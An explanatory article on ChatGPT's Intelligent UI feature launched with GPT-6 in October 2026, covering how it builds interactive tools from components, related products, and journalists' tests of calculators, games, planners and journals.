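# ChatGPT's ability to build custom apps without coding

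## What ChatGPT's app-building feature is

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began releasing Intelligent UI, a feature of its chatbot ChatGPT. UI is short for user interface, the part of a program that people see and operate. Until then ChatGPT had answered mostly in text. With Intelligent UI it can also put graphics, buttons, forms and small working programs into an answer. For example, someone who asks for help with a restaurant bill may get a bill splitter with boxes to fill in. The user writes no code. The small interactive programs that ChatGPT makes inside a conversation are called generated tools, though journalists more often call them apps or mini apps.

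The feature came with GPT-6, a new family of language models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the start date as 7 October for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and 8 October for the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The first press reports did not focus on apps. Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) described more visual responses, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* opened with the complaint that a text explanation leaves readers to work out which parts apply to them. OpenAI's launch entry uses the word "tools", while TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds*, published on 7 November, uses the term "custom apps". For that article, Becca Caddy tried to make six tools, mainly to see whether they would be useful or only entertaining.

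### What a user types and receives

The user types an ordinary request in the Chat tab, the part of ChatGPT for questions and conversation, and ChatGPT picks a format for the answer. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes two examples from OpenAI's press briefing on the day of the release. In one, a user asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle, and ChatGPT broke down the whole design, with a picture of each main part and a way to click through for more about it. In the other, a user asked for a plan for a lamb roast and received pictures of the dishes and a recipe that adjusted the ingredient quantities when the user changed the number of guests. With a text recipe, the user would have to recalculate the quantities or send another message.

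Simple questions still get plain text, but a user can ask ChatGPT at any point to redo an answer in interactive form. TechRadar points out that there is no fixed format, so users can also request something specific from the start, such as a map, a calculator or a tool with sliders. Aarush Selvan, a product manager at OpenAI, told reporters that for planning a recipe or a trip, or for learning something, "the most helpful answers aren't just text". OpenAI chose the bicycle and lamb roast examples, so they show what the company wants from the feature but not how often it works.

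### Plans and models

Which model makes the tool depends on the user's plan, and in one case on a setting.

| Plan or setting | Model in the Chat tab | Intelligent UI |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | GPT-6 Luna | Rollout from 8 October 2026 |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | Rollout from 7 October 2026; in Enterprise, subject to administrators' settings |
| "Pro" reasoning option | GPT-6 Astra | Not available |

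ChatGPT lets users choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Intelligent UI works at every setting from Instant, the lowest, up to Extra High. It does not work with the highest setting, Pro, which runs on a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

People on the Free and Go plans get Luna, while Plus subscribers get Sol. OpenAI describes the two models as having different balances between capability and cost, so a reader who repeats a Plus reviewer's request on a free account may see a different result.

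Little about the feature changed during the autumn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026), the Chinese edition of the release notes, lists no changes to Intelligent UI in its entries up to 30 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, but these went to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and Codex, which is for software development. Regular Chat kept its existing models. The Pro option became faster on 16 October and gained the ability to run several agents in parallel, but it did not get Intelligent UI. So far as OpenAI has announced, a test from the second week of October and one from late November examined the same models.

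The most similar feature released in that period was Space, a shared area for pages, slides and files, which became available to Plus subscribers on 20 November. People can use it to make interactive pages with ChatGPT and edit them together. OpenAI suggests making a to-do list that updates itself or a study guide with a 3D model to explore. These pages can do some of the same things as generated tools, but they have their own place in the sidebar, and users on the Free plan cannot open pages that others have shared.

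### Four things that go by the name of app

"Building an app in ChatGPT" can refer to four different activities, and the same news story may slide from one to another.

A generated tool appears in the conversation as part of an answer, and the user works with it there. Examples include the bill splitter and the versions of *Pac-Man* and *Pong* that ChatGPT made at TechRadar's request before Caddy's test.

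ChatGPT Sites is a separate feature for making websites and apps that other people can visit. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites* product page, the user describes an idea, tries out the site in a browser inside ChatGPT while it is still being built, asks for changes, and then publishes it to selected people, a workspace or the public. The page's examples include a budget tracker and a client portal. A published app is a program like these that runs outside the conversation that produced it, at its own web address or in an app store. OpenAI opened Sites as a public beta on 9 July 2026 but excluded the Free and Go plans, while Intelligent UI is available on both.

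Other companies' apps can also connect to ChatGPT, so that a user can reach an outside service without leaving the chat. With OpenTable, for instance, a user can ask for a table for four on Friday, see the free times in the answer and select one to book it. The restaurant data and booking system belong to OpenTable, and ChatGPT does not build an app. Since July OpenAI has listed these connections in a Plugin Directory, which replaced its App Directory, so recent announcements tend to call them plugins. One plugin, Lovable, from Lovable Labs, makes apps and websites from a description. OpenAI's example requests for it include an AI-powered customer support app. A user who types such a request has built an app in ChatGPT without coding, but through Lovable rather than Intelligent UI.

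The remaining meaning covers programs that people write with Codex or ChatGPT Work. The result is a set of code files, which can be as large as any other software project and which the owner can take elsewhere. For example, a developer with a faulty web page can have Codex open the page in a browser, read its error messages and network traffic, and change the code. This category overlaps with Sites, because users make Sites within Work or Codex and can start one from an existing Codex project. Some Codex users are professional programmers who check every change. Others describe what they want and accept the code without reading it closely, a practice known as vibe coding.

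Because of these distinctions, evidence about one kind of app may not apply to another. A published app can leak its visitors' data, but that risk hardly applies to a bill splitter that one person uses once. Likewise, a journalist's good experience with a holiday planner in the chat doesn't show whether ChatGPT can build a client portal fit for a business.

### Components, sessions and persistence

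A component is a ready-made piece of interface, such as a button, slider, table or chart. The bill splitter might have a number box for the total, a slider for the tip, a button that adds another diner and text showing what each person owes. Logic must connect these components so that the amount changes when the slider moves. OpenAI said at its briefing that the GPT-6 models draw on a library of components, so ChatGPT does not have to create the slider from scratch each time.

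A session lasts from when a person opens a tool until they close it or leave. During a session, the tool can hold whatever the user has entered, such as the total, the tip and the diners' names in a bill splitter. Persistence means keeping that data after the session ends, so that it is there next time. A bill splitter hardly needs persistence, since people have little use for old bills, but a budget tracker is close to useless without it, because its purpose is to compare spending from month to month.

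ChatGPT keeps a history of chats, so a user may be able to scroll back to a tool from last week, but the tool may not still hold the figures typed into it. When OpenAI introduced interactive flashcards on 22 September 2026, two weeks before Intelligent UI, it wrote that ChatGPT automatically saves the cards in the user's library, where they can be opened for another round of practice. It did not say in that entry whether ChatGPT also saves the learner's record of right and wrong answers. In the launch entry for Intelligent UI, OpenAI did not mention saving the feature's calculators, bill splitters and games.

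Sites can have their own storage. On 20 October, OpenAI began letting users in shared workspaces copy and adapt a colleague's Site, and noted that the copy leaves out the original's database records and stored files. A program needs such records to keep information about its users between visits, and they are one reason a published app needs more maintenance than a tool in a chat.

### Earlier features and rival products

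People without programming skills had been making things with chatbots for three years by the time Intelligent UI appeared. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose by writing instructions and adding files. A teacher could make a grammar tutor, for example, and share it with a class. The tutor was still a chatbot, so students typed messages and mostly read text in return. In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs and move their owners to plugins. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record that from 26 October members of the affected Enterprise workspaces could no longer create new custom GPTs.

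Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, came closer to ChatGPT's app-building feature in June 2024, when it added artifacts to its chatbot Claude. An artifact appears in a panel beside the conversation and can be a document, a drawing or a running web page. A user who asked for a simple game or a loan calculator could watch Claude write the code and then use the program in the panel. Users could already make apps without writing code themselves, although the code was visible and they normally had to ask for a program.

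Google went further in November 2025, when it released what Wheatley calls a "Generative Interface" with its Gemini 3 model. The phrase has become a general term for an interface that a model makes on request for one question or task. Users could ask Google's chatbot a question and get an interactive page made to answer it. Wheatley's first impression of Intelligent UI, on launch day, was that it was somewhat similar to Google's feature but more colourful and with more graphics. Both products may answer a question with a small program that the user didn't think to request.

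OpenAI added interactive features to ChatGPT one type at a time. From 8 June 2026, answers could include interactive bar, line, pie and scatter charts. Quizzes followed on 14 August and flashcards on 22 September. On 21 August, OpenAI announced that other interactive content would begin to appear on the web while ChatGPT was still generating it, so ChatGPT was already making such content by then. In May, OpenAI had also removed canvas, a separate editing panel for text and code, from its then current models and put writing and coding directly into chat responses. Intelligent UI expanded these existing abilities. From October, a student who could already ask for flashcards could also ask for a revision timetable with sliders or a game about the periodic table, without waiting for OpenAI to announce a feature for either.

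The most recent rival product is Claude's desktop app feature, which Tom's Guide's *Claude just got a major update* reported on 26 November 2026. Claude can now make desktop apps from a description, and the suggestions include a budgeting app and a meal planner. Users open these apps directly from their computer instead of searching for them in old chats.

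## How ChatGPT builds an interface while it answers

OpenAI's launch post of 7 October 2026, *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone*, describes Intelligent UI as a sequence of steps. GPT-6 first judges whether an interface would help with the request. If it would, the model chooses components from a library and arranges them. A compiler then turns the model's output into a working interface and displays it while the rest of the answer is still arriving. OpenAI has explained the order of these steps better than how each one works, so some of the detail has to come from inference and from similar systems whose makers publish more.

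### Deciding whether an interface would help

The formats OpenAI lists for Intelligent UI include side-by-side comparisons and diagrams, which a reader may only need to look at, and calculators and games, which have to respond to user input. The model therefore has to determine whether an answer needs more than plain text and, if so, whether the added element needs to be interactive.

Suppose someone asks, "If I save $200 a month for 30 years at 6%, how much will I have?" One number answers the question. A calculator with sliders helps only if the person also wants to try $250 a month or 4%, and ChatGPT has to guess whether they do. If it guesses wrong, someone who wanted the number has to look for it among a set of controls, or someone who wanted to experiment has to ask again. OpenAI's release notes contain no rule for the choice and no figure for how often users ask ChatGPT to redo an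 answer in another form, which would be a fair measure of how often it guesses wrong.

Anthropic similarly lets its model decide when to build a visual. According to Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations*, the feature is on by default, though a user can also ask for a visual with a phrase such as "draw this as a diagram". One of the company's examples is an interactive compound interest curve. Anthropic is more definite than OpenAI about the purpose of these visuals, which is to help a user understand the subject under discussion. They are temporary, and change or disappear as the conversation moves on. OpenAI promises interactive experiences that people can explore and also use directly, which fits less well with being temporary, since someone using a bill splitter needs it until the bill is settled.

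### From prepared lessons to a library of components

ChatGPT had a form of interactive compound interest lesson seven months before Intelligent UI. OpenAI announced interactive visual explanations in *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 10 March, and said that 140 million people a week used ChatGPT to understand math and science concepts. According to the software site Techraisal, the first release covered more than 70 concepts. They included Hooke's law and the Pythagorean theorem, with shapes and graphs that changed as the user altered the inputs, and compound interest, with sliders.

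A fixed list of topics suggests that OpenAI had prepared a module for each one and that ChatGPT displayed the one that matched the question. If so, OpenAI would have needed to correct a mistake in the compound interest formula only once. The number of modules may have grown over the summer. The outlet RuntimeWire reported in August that it had found 467 types of "Learning Block", but it is the only source for that number, and a block could be anything from a whole lesson to a single chart.

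With Intelligent UI, the ready-made parts are individual components. For each request, GPT-6 chooses which components to use, their order and labels, and the logic that connects them. ChatGPT can therefore make a calculator for a subject that nobody at OpenAI prepared for, such as the cost of keeping three alpacas. However, the logic may be new each time, and no person checks it before the user sees it.

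Alternatively, the model can write a whole web page in free code, as Claude can with artifacts. The model writes the page's structure, its styling and the program that makes it respond, and a browser runs the result. For a slider, the model has to write code that sets the size and colours, reads the handle's position, passes the value to a formula and displays the result on the page. With a component library, the model can write something equivalent to "slider, labelled Monthly deposit, from 0 to 1,000, starting at 200", and existing software draws the slider and makes it work.

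OpenAI's release notes do not show the notation GPT-6 uses to write such instructions. OpenUI, an open-source project from the company Thesys, has published a notation for the same purpose, called OpenUI Lang. It has no announced connection with ChatGPT, but it shows what such a language involves. A developer defines and registers a set of components, and the model's output can use only those components. The developer also specifies what information each component takes, using Zod, a tool for checking the form of data. The software can then reject a slider whose maximum is a word instead of a number.

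#### Speed

Language models write in tokens, which are often about as long as a short word. Most produce them one at a time, so a shorter description of an interface takes less time to write. According to OpenUI, its language needs up to 67% fewer tokens than the equivalent in JSON, a common format for structured data. At that rate, a 900-token description would shrink to about 300 tokens, and a model writing 100 tokens a second would finish in three seconds instead of nine.

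This figure is a best case from the language's own maker. OpenUI compared its language with two JSON-based formats that also describe components, not with a whole web page written in free-form code. The saving over a whole page is probably larger, because the page has to spell out styling and behaviour that a library already contains. OpenUI counted tokens with GPT-5's encoder and didn't measure waiting time for this figure. ChatGPT may also use a notation that is longer or shorter than OpenUI Lang.

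#### Consistency

A company can test a ready-made slider once, on phones and laptops and with a keyboard and a mouse, and every tool that uses the slider benefits. When the model writes free code, it creates the controls and layout again for each page. Two requests for the same calculator may produce pages that look nothing alike, and one of them may not fit on a phone.

Components do not prevent bad design. GPT-6 can still put the controls in a confusing order, or cap the deposit slider at $500 when the user saves $800. The checks on form can distinguish a number from a word, but they accept both 6 and 0.06, and a formula that expects one will give a badly wrong result with the other.

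#### Range

Free code can produce more kinds of app than a component library, because a browser will run almost any program that a model can write, while a library contains only what somebody put into it. Sliders, tables and charts are enough for a bill splitter but poorly suited to *Pac-Man*, which TechRadar got ChatGPT to make, so it is unclear how ChatGPT builds the games in OpenAI's list. The library may include a blank drawing area with its own small programs, or ChatGPT may sometimes write free code alongside its components. OpenAI doesn't explain this in its release notes. If ChatGPT uses both methods, its games would lack some of the consistency that its calculators gain from the library.

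### Drawing the interface before the answer is complete

Streaming suits text better than programs because half a paragraph is still readable. A browser can show the top of a web page before the rest has loaded, but it can't run a script until the whole script has arrived. A compiler that works with components can avoid much of this wait by handling each one as a complete unit. Once the description of the deposit slider is complete, the compiler can draw it, even if the model hasn't started on the chart below. OpenUI designed its language this way so that the interface appears as the tokens arrive. OpenAI says that its compiler also draws the interface during streaming, but the size of the units is an inference from systems like OpenUI's.

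A tool may therefore look ready before it works. In a savings calculator, the slider could appear a second or two before the formula that uses its value, and moving it during that time would change nothing. A careful designer would lock the controls until the logic was in place. OpenAI does not mention in its release notes whether ChatGPT does this.

OpenAI tells Enterprise customers that the feature works on "supported clients", meaning versions of the ChatGPT app or website that can display it. This wording is consistent with the components being built into the app. A phone app without a slider component could not draw a slider, however well GPT-6 described it. If the model wrote complete web pages instead, the app would mainly need a window to run them in.

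#### Starting to answer while still thinking

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 can also begin to answer while it is still thinking or using tools, such as web search, and then add more findings without another prompt. For instance, someone planning a weekend in Lisbon might read about neighbourhoods while ChatGPT is still looking up train times. This differs from streaming, which controls how the answer appears once the model is writing it.

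ChatGPT may have less information when it writes the first part of such an answer than when it writes the last. This does little harm in text, because a later paragraph can correct an earlier one, but it could matter more with a tool. If ChatGPT drew a savings calculator with a starting rate of 6% and then found that banks were paying 3%, the user might already have written down a result. OpenAI describes later additions to an answer, but doesn't explain in its release notes whether ChatGPT changes a tool that is already on the screen.

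OpenAI has published one speed figure. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Instant starts answering questions that need a web search 44% sooner than GPT-5.6 Instant did. The percentage alone doesn't show how long the wait was, but a hypothetical five-second wait would fall to 2.8 seconds. The figure may not apply to a savings calculator, which normally needs no search.

The 44% figure also measures only how soon an answer starts. A model that begins writing before it has finished searching will produce its first words earlier, even if the complete answer takes as long as before. For someone waiting for a tool, the useful measurement would be the time from sending the request to having working controls. The 44% figure doesn't measure that time or whether the tool is correct.

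### How OpenAI trained and judged the interfaces

Even a model that is good with text seems to need specific training to write in a component language. OpenUI's *Introducing OUI-1*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a model that Thesys trained for this one purpose. Thesys started from Google's DiffusionGemma, and the finished model is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. It scored 71.7% on the Generative UI Benchmark, 5.5 times the original model's score, which must therefore have been about 13%.

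Thesys trained the model in three phases. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good output, and the second was self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. The third covered 27 component libraries and was meant to make the skill general, since a model trained on a single library might memorize its components and fail when a developer registered different ones. Thesys makes the language, trained the model and reported the score, so the result is weak evidence about how OUI-1 compares with rivals. The gap between the trained and untrained versions is more informative because it suggests that a model can write fluently and still be bad at composing interfaces from a fixed set of components.

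Intelligent UI works with Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the Pro option, perhaps because OpenAI trained only Sol and Luna to use the component library. OpenAI introduced Astra as its most intelligent model yet, with leading coding abilities, so a lack of general programming skill is probably not the reason. OpenAI may also have decided that Pro users would rather have long, thorough answers than interactive features such as sliders. OpenAI gives no reason in its release notes.

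OpenAI says that it trained GPT-6 to make interfaces and judged the results on clarity, usefulness and completeness. For the savings calculator, clarity might mean labels that a person without financial training can follow. Usefulness might mean letting the person change the values they are likely to want to change, such as the deposit. Completeness might mean that the "Reset" button works and the chart has a scale.

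None of the three words means correct. A calculator could have plain labels, convenient sliders and a full set of working buttons, and still use the wrong formula. A judge who looked only at the screen might miss the error and give it high marks. OpenAI may well count accuracy as part of usefulness, but the criteria alone don't show whether the judges checked the calculations.

In its release notes, OpenAI doesn't give the interfaces' scores in these evaluations, say whether the judges were people or models, report a failure rate, or compare Sol with Luna on this task. Google, by contrast, published a study that compared generated interfaces with other kinds of answer. The information OpenAI has published shows what it was aiming for, but not how often GPT-6 succeeds.

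### A savings calculator and its hidden assumptions

Suppose the person with $200 a month does get a calculator, with sliders for the monthly deposit, the number of years and the interest rate. They set the sliders to $200, 30 years and 6%, and the tool compounds the interest monthly. It has to add up 360 deposits, each grown for a different length of time.

The monthly rate is 6% divided by 12, or 0.5%. If each deposit goes in at the end of the month, the last one earns nothing. The deposit before it has grown by a factor of 1.005, the one before that by 1.005², and so on back to the first, which has grown by 1.005³⁵⁹. The sum of such a series has a short formula:

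FV = P((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r

Here FV is the future value, P is the monthly deposit, r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of deposits. With P = 200, r = 0.005 and n = 360, (1 + r)ⁿ is about 6.0226. The future value is therefore 200 × 5.0226 / 0.005, or about $200,900. The saver has paid in $72,000 of this, and the remaining $128,900 or so is interest.

#### Where the calculation runs

When the user drags the deposit slider to $250, their own phone or computer most likely recalculates the total, using a formula that GPT-6 wrote once as part of the tool. That would make the response almost instant, and the same settings would always give the same total. This is an inference, because OpenAI says people can use the tools directly in the conversation but doesn't specify in its release notes where the calculation happens.

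The slider could also send its new position to OpenAI's servers, where either an ordinary program or the model itself would calculate a new total. A program there would be as reliable as one on the user's device, but slower. If the model recalculated the total each time the slider moved, it could make a new mistake each time. ChatGPT might also calculate some numbers in advance and put them into the tool as fixed values. OpenAI's help centre lists separate features for running Python code and for reviewing the code behind a data analysis, so ChatGPT can also calculate outside a generated tool.

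A user can check whether the calculation runs on their device by turning off the internet connection after the tool has loaded and then moving a slider. If the total still changes, the device is doing the calculation. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the app may disable its tools when offline.

#### What the sliders leave out

Whichever machine calculates it, the $200,900 balance after 30 years is in future dollars, which will buy less than today's. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, they will be about 2.1 times as high by then (1.025³⁰), and dividing the balance by that factor gives about $95,800 in today's money. A calculator that shows $200,900 and one that shows $95,800 can both be correct and have the same three sliders, so the user may not know whether ChatGPT adjusted for inflation. A user who reads $200,900 as today's money may expect the savings to buy about twice as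 much as they will.

Inflation makes a large difference, but it is one of several assumptions in the tool's logic. In the table, the sliders stay at $200, 30 years and 6%, and one assumption changes at a time.

| What the tool assumes | Balance after 30 years | In today's money, at 2.5% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits at the end of each month, 0.5% interest a month | $200,900 | $95,800 |
| Deposits at the start of each month | $201,900 | $96,300 |
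| 6% as the total growth in a year, after compounding | $194,900 | $92,900 |
| Charges that reduce the yearly rate from 6% to 5% | $166,500 | $79,400 |
| A deposit that rises by 2.5% each year | $264,000 | $125,900 |

Some of these choices hardly matter, such as the date of the deposit, which changes the balance by about $1,000 over 30 years. But charges reduce the balance by more than $34,000, and a tool that ignores them will make an expensive investment fund look as good as a cheap one. The last row concerns the saver's behaviour. Most people's pay rises over 30 years, so a deposit that stays at $200 becomes a shrinking share of their income, and a tool that keeps it fixed may be too pessimistic.

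Large mistakes are easier to catch. If the tool applied 6% every month instead of every year, it would show the saver a total of more than $4 trillion, which nobody would believe. A total of $194,900 instead of $200,900 would not look wrong. In a Claude artifact, a user who can read code could open it and look for the formula. OpenAI's launch entry does not mention an equivalent view for Intelligent UI, so the simplest check is to ask ChatGPT for the formula and a list of assumptions, and to compare the total with the result from an established calculator. The user can then request a fourth slider for inflation, but is likely to think of it only if they already know that inflation matters.

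## What journalists found when they built apps with it

Becca Caddy tested six generated tools, ranging from holiday planners to moral dilemmas, in an article TechRadar published on 7 November 2026. Caddy calls the results surprising in the headline, which could mean the tools were better or worse than expected. Four other tests, all published within the same three weeks, cover restaurant bills, a job offer, internet contracts, arcade games, a holiday, coffee and Formula 1.

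### Getting a tool instead of text

Two testers didn't get a working tool at first. One was Komando (2026), who describes in a column of technology tips, *Make ChatGPT build you a calculator instead of giving you a lecture*, asking whether a sister's weekend consulting job was worth taking. ChatGPT replied with a paragraph about work-life balance and long-term goals. Komando then asked for a calculator and got one, with sliders for hours, pay rate, taxes and mileage. The first answer was reasonable enough, since people take jobs for more than money, but it didn't include the number the sister needed.

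The other case involved a game. Caddy (2026) tested ChatGPT for an earlier TechRadar article, *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation*, published on 21 October, asking for five arcade classics and then for altered versions of them. The first game, *Snake*, worked straight away. When Caddy asked for a neon cyberpunk version, ChatGPT returned the program's code, which is little use to someone who only wants to play. Caddy then asked for a game playable in the conversation, which solved the problem.

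The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the wrong formats. Four of Caddy's five opening prompts told ChatGPT to put the game inside the conversation, and all four produced a playable game. But the fifth, for *Space Invaders*, asked only for something "fully playable", and it worked too. Both times ChatGPT chose the wrong format, the tester got a tool after one more message.

A setting that Komando found under Settings > Personalization > "Layout and Visuals" can also cause the problem. If a user has chosen "Simple" there, ChatGPT cuts back on visuals and interactive elements, although it may still show some. Intelligent UI also doesn't work in Voice mode or the Work tab. If ChatGPT still answers a request for a calculator in plain text, Komando suggests replying "Make this an interactive calculator."

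### Calculators

Three testers asked for calculators and got them. In *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, written for the phone site Android Authority, Pathak (2026) asked for a bill splitter, and ChatGPT produced a clean one in a couple of seconds. Users could set the tip, choose the number of people, and enter a custom split if a friend wanted to pay more. Pathak thought it went well but wondered who needed it.

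The custom split is the feature most worth checking. Suppose three people share a $100 bill and add an 18% tip. The total is $118 and an equal share is $39.33, but three of those make only $117.99, so someone must pay an extra cent. If one friend then offers $50, the others should owe $34 each. If the tool left their shares at $39.33, the three payments would total $128.66. Pathak describes the tool's options and design but doesn't include any calculations like these.

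Komando does show the arithmetic. The sister's offer was $30 an hour for two five-hour days, with about an hour's drive each way:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay: 10 hours at $30 | $300 |
| Taxes at 30% | −$90 |
| Gas and parking: 2 days at $27.50 | −$55 |
| Left over | $155 |
| Time: 10 hours of work and 4 of driving | 14 hours |
| Take-home pay per hour | $11.07 |

The sum is right, and it matches the $11 an hour that the sister saw when she set the sliders to the offer. She turned the job down. The low figure depends heavily on Komando's instruction in the prompt to count driving as working time. Without it, a calculator could have divided $155 by 10 hours and shown $15.50, which would also have been correct.

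Komando's prompt leaves at least one other choice to ChatGPT. Komando asks for a slider for round-trip miles but doesn't give the cost per mile that the tool needs to turn miles into dollars. For a 60-mile round trip on each of the two days, fuel at 15 cents a mile would cost $18, while a rate of 70 cents, which also covers wear on the car, would bring the total to $84. Spread over 14 hours, the $66 difference is $4.71 an hour, more than 40% of the final figure. Komando also asks ChatGPT to print the formula under the calculator, so users can see which rate the tool applies.

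The third calculator compared internet contracts in Greece. In *Το δωρεάν εργαλείο του ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT's free tool"), an article for the technology site Techmaniacs, Koumpouras (2026) had ChatGPT compare offers from Telekom and DEH, an electricity company that also sells fibre connections. Discounts make such offers awkward to compare. For example, one DEH promotion that the site reported at the time waived three monthly fees.

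In a hypothetical example, DEH charges €24 a month over a two-year contract and waives three months, while a rival charges €22 with no discount. DEH's customers pay €504 over the two years and the rival's pay €528, so a calculator that leaves out the free months will recommend the wrong contract. Koumpouras advises users to give ChatGPT exact data if they want accurate results. If the prompt includes the prices and discounts, ChatGPT only has to calculate the totals, rather than also having to find current prices and any discounts in the small print.

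### Games

All five of Caddy's original games were playable. *Snake* had responsive controls and a speed slider, and *Pong* had easy, normal and hard settings. *Tetris* had intuitive controls and its blocks stacked as they should, though Caddy had expected it to be buggy because so much happens in it at once. The favourite was the *Pac-Man* version, which ChatGPT renamed *Maze Muncher*.

These programs are fairly easy for a language model. Beginners have written versions of *Snake* and *Pong* as exercises for decades, and GPT-6's training data probably includes many of them. The altered games are a harder test because they combine familiar rules with new ones, and the results were less consistent.

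In the altered *Tetris*, the rules were supposed to change each time the player cleared a line. ChatGPT made this work, and Caddy enjoyed the unpredictability. The neon *Snake* had its new mechanics once it ran in the chat. For *Pac-Man*, Caddy wanted a haunted 1980s arcade where every ten orbs collected would trigger a surprise, such as a shifting wall or an extra ghost. ChatGPT included the ghosts and secret passages, but they were there from the start instead of being triggered by collecting orbs.

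The altered *Space Invaders*, which ChatGPT called *First Contact*, was meant to let the player negotiate with the aliens as well as shoot them. Decisions between rounds would unlock weapons, stop the invasion or make the next attack worse. Caddy liked the idea but never survived the first level and so couldn't tell whether it worked well.

Caddy counted the haunted *Pac-Man* as a success because it was quick, easy to control and fun. But it did not fully meet its specification, because one rule took effect before its condition was true. This fault hardly matters in a game, but it would in a bill splitter. Many restaurants add a service charge only for large groups, and a bill splitter with the same fault would add it for everyone. If the charge was 12.5%, a couple with an $80 bill would pay $10 too much.

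### Plans and recipes

Pathak also asked for a three-day trip to Goa, India, focused on food. ChatGPT made a plan with three tabs and asked about areas and activities to refine it. Each day had a timetable with place details, suggestions of what to order, and a checkmark for each finished activity. After Pathak answered the questions, ChatGPT revised the itinerary and offered a budgeting tool for two people.

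Pathak found the questions and the budgeting tool useful. ChatGPT could provide both in text, but tabs let a traveller look at one day at a time, and ready-made questions save them from thinking of every preference before they start. Pathak doesn't mention checking the restaurants' opening hours or prices, so the test is better evidence for the plan's format than for its accuracy, and a traveller would still need to look those details up.

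Koumpouras reports success with a different kind of planning, an interactive tool for interior decoration.

The coffee guide had the most mixed results. Pathak usually makes coffee with an AeroPress (a hand-operated press) or by pouring water through a filter, and needs a new recipe when an unusual bean doesn't suit the normal one. ChatGPT offered to build a complete brewing companion. It had presets for the coffee, variables to adjust by hand, recipe steps, a timer and a journal for tasting notes. Pathak found the visual calculator and the steps helpful, and would consider asking for a one-off recipe guide again. The timer did not work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole tool.

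Unlike a bill splitter, a timer has to keep running without input from the user. ChatGPT can evidently make programs that do this, because *Snake* and *Tetris* also have to keep moving without the player, and Caddy's versions ran well. Pathak's timer may have failed because of the way ChatGPT built it, or because of the model or device Pathak used. Whatever the cause, someone making coffee can easily use the clock on a phone instead.

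### Live information and saved records

Pathak's Formula 1 tool looked sleek and showed the schedule, the next race and some news. But it listed only the top three drivers in the standings, and Pathak had to go to the official website for the rest and for the full schedule. A follow-up request might have fixed these gaps. A more basic problem, disclosed in small text at the end, was that the tool did not update automatically, so Pathak would have to run the prompt again the next week.

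How much this matters depends on how often the information changes. A racing calendar seldom changes during a season, so a copy from October may still be correct in November, but the standings change after every race. A user who returned to the tool a week later could find an accurate calendar beside outdated standings, both presented in the same clean design. The note at the bottom was therefore useful, even though it disappointed Pathak.

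The coffee journal had a similar limit with a worse consequence. Pathak could enter tasting notes easily, but the tool kept them only for the current session. ChatGPT can replace an old Formula 1 table by looking up the results again, but it can't recover lost tasting notes that way. People may also assume that a form labelled "Journal" will keep their entries, and may write several before discovering that it doesn't.

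Komando ran into the same limit with the pay calculator. The slider settings don't carry over to a new chat, so Komando advises readers to take a screenshot of the result. That is good enough for a single job offer, but someone comparing five over a month would have five screenshots and no way to change the tax rate in all of them at once.

The limit affects the trip planner too. Pathak concluded that Intelligent UI can't store data beyond the session, so checkmarks made on the first day of a three-day holiday may be gone by the second. The article doesn't describe anyone using the planner on a trip. Pathak also complained that ChatGPT has no single place where people can find all the tools they have made.

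Three weeks later, in TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs*, Barlow (2026) tested a feature that addresses both complaints, though not for tools in the chat. Space is OpenAI's new shared area. It replaces the Library in the sidebar, and some of its pages can update themselves. Barlow liked it until making a presentation meant going back to the chat. A Formula 1 page in Space might avoid the faults Pathak found, but the user has to know that Space exists and pay for a plan that includes it.

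There is a slower route for records that a whole household needs. In *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, published by Tom's Guide on 18 November, Caswell (2026) built a family organization website in about 15 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't run in the Chat tab, so the test is not evidence about Intelligent UI. Caswell describes the result as a website "I'd actually use", but the article appeared a day after the model's release, so this is more a prediction than a record of use.

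Fifteen minutes is about 450 times as long as the roughly two seconds Pathak waited for a bill splitter, and too long to wait at a restaurant table. But for a site that a family opens every day, 15 minutes spread over a year is about two and a half seconds a day, close to the wait for a new bill splitter each time. This figure excludes the work of keeping the site running and applies only if the family still uses it after a year.

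### Results by type of task

The table groups the results by what the user needed, so one tool can appear more than once. The coffee guide, for example, contained both instructions and a journal.

| Type of task | Request and tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-off calculation | Bill splitter (Pathak) | Worked |
| | Take-home pay (Komando) | Worked, and the published sum is correct |
| | Internet contracts (Koumpouras) | ChatGPT made the calculator; accuracy depends on exact data |
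| Explanation | Coffee recipe steps (Pathak) | Helpful, but the timer failed twice |
| Planning | Three days in Goa (Pathak) | Useful |
| | Interior decoration (Koumpouras) | Successful |
| Game | Five arcade classics (Caddy) | All playable; altered versions had some faults |
| Live information | Formula 1 (Pathak) | No automatic updates; only the top three in the standings |
| Stored records | Coffee journal (Pathak) | Entries last for one session |
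| | Slider settings (Komando) | Start again in a new chat |

Calculations have the broadest support, since three testers tried them and none reported a failure. Two testers had good results with planning. Only one tester made games, but that tester made five. Two testers independently found that the tools don't save data for later. Only Pathak tried live information, but the tool itself displayed a notice that it couldn't provide it, so the finding doesn't rest on Pathak's impression alone.

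In most of the successes, the user could finish the task in one sitting, and the information was either in the prompt or unlikely to change before they finished. The exception to this pattern is the coffee timer, which failed even though brewing takes a few minutes and needs no outside data.

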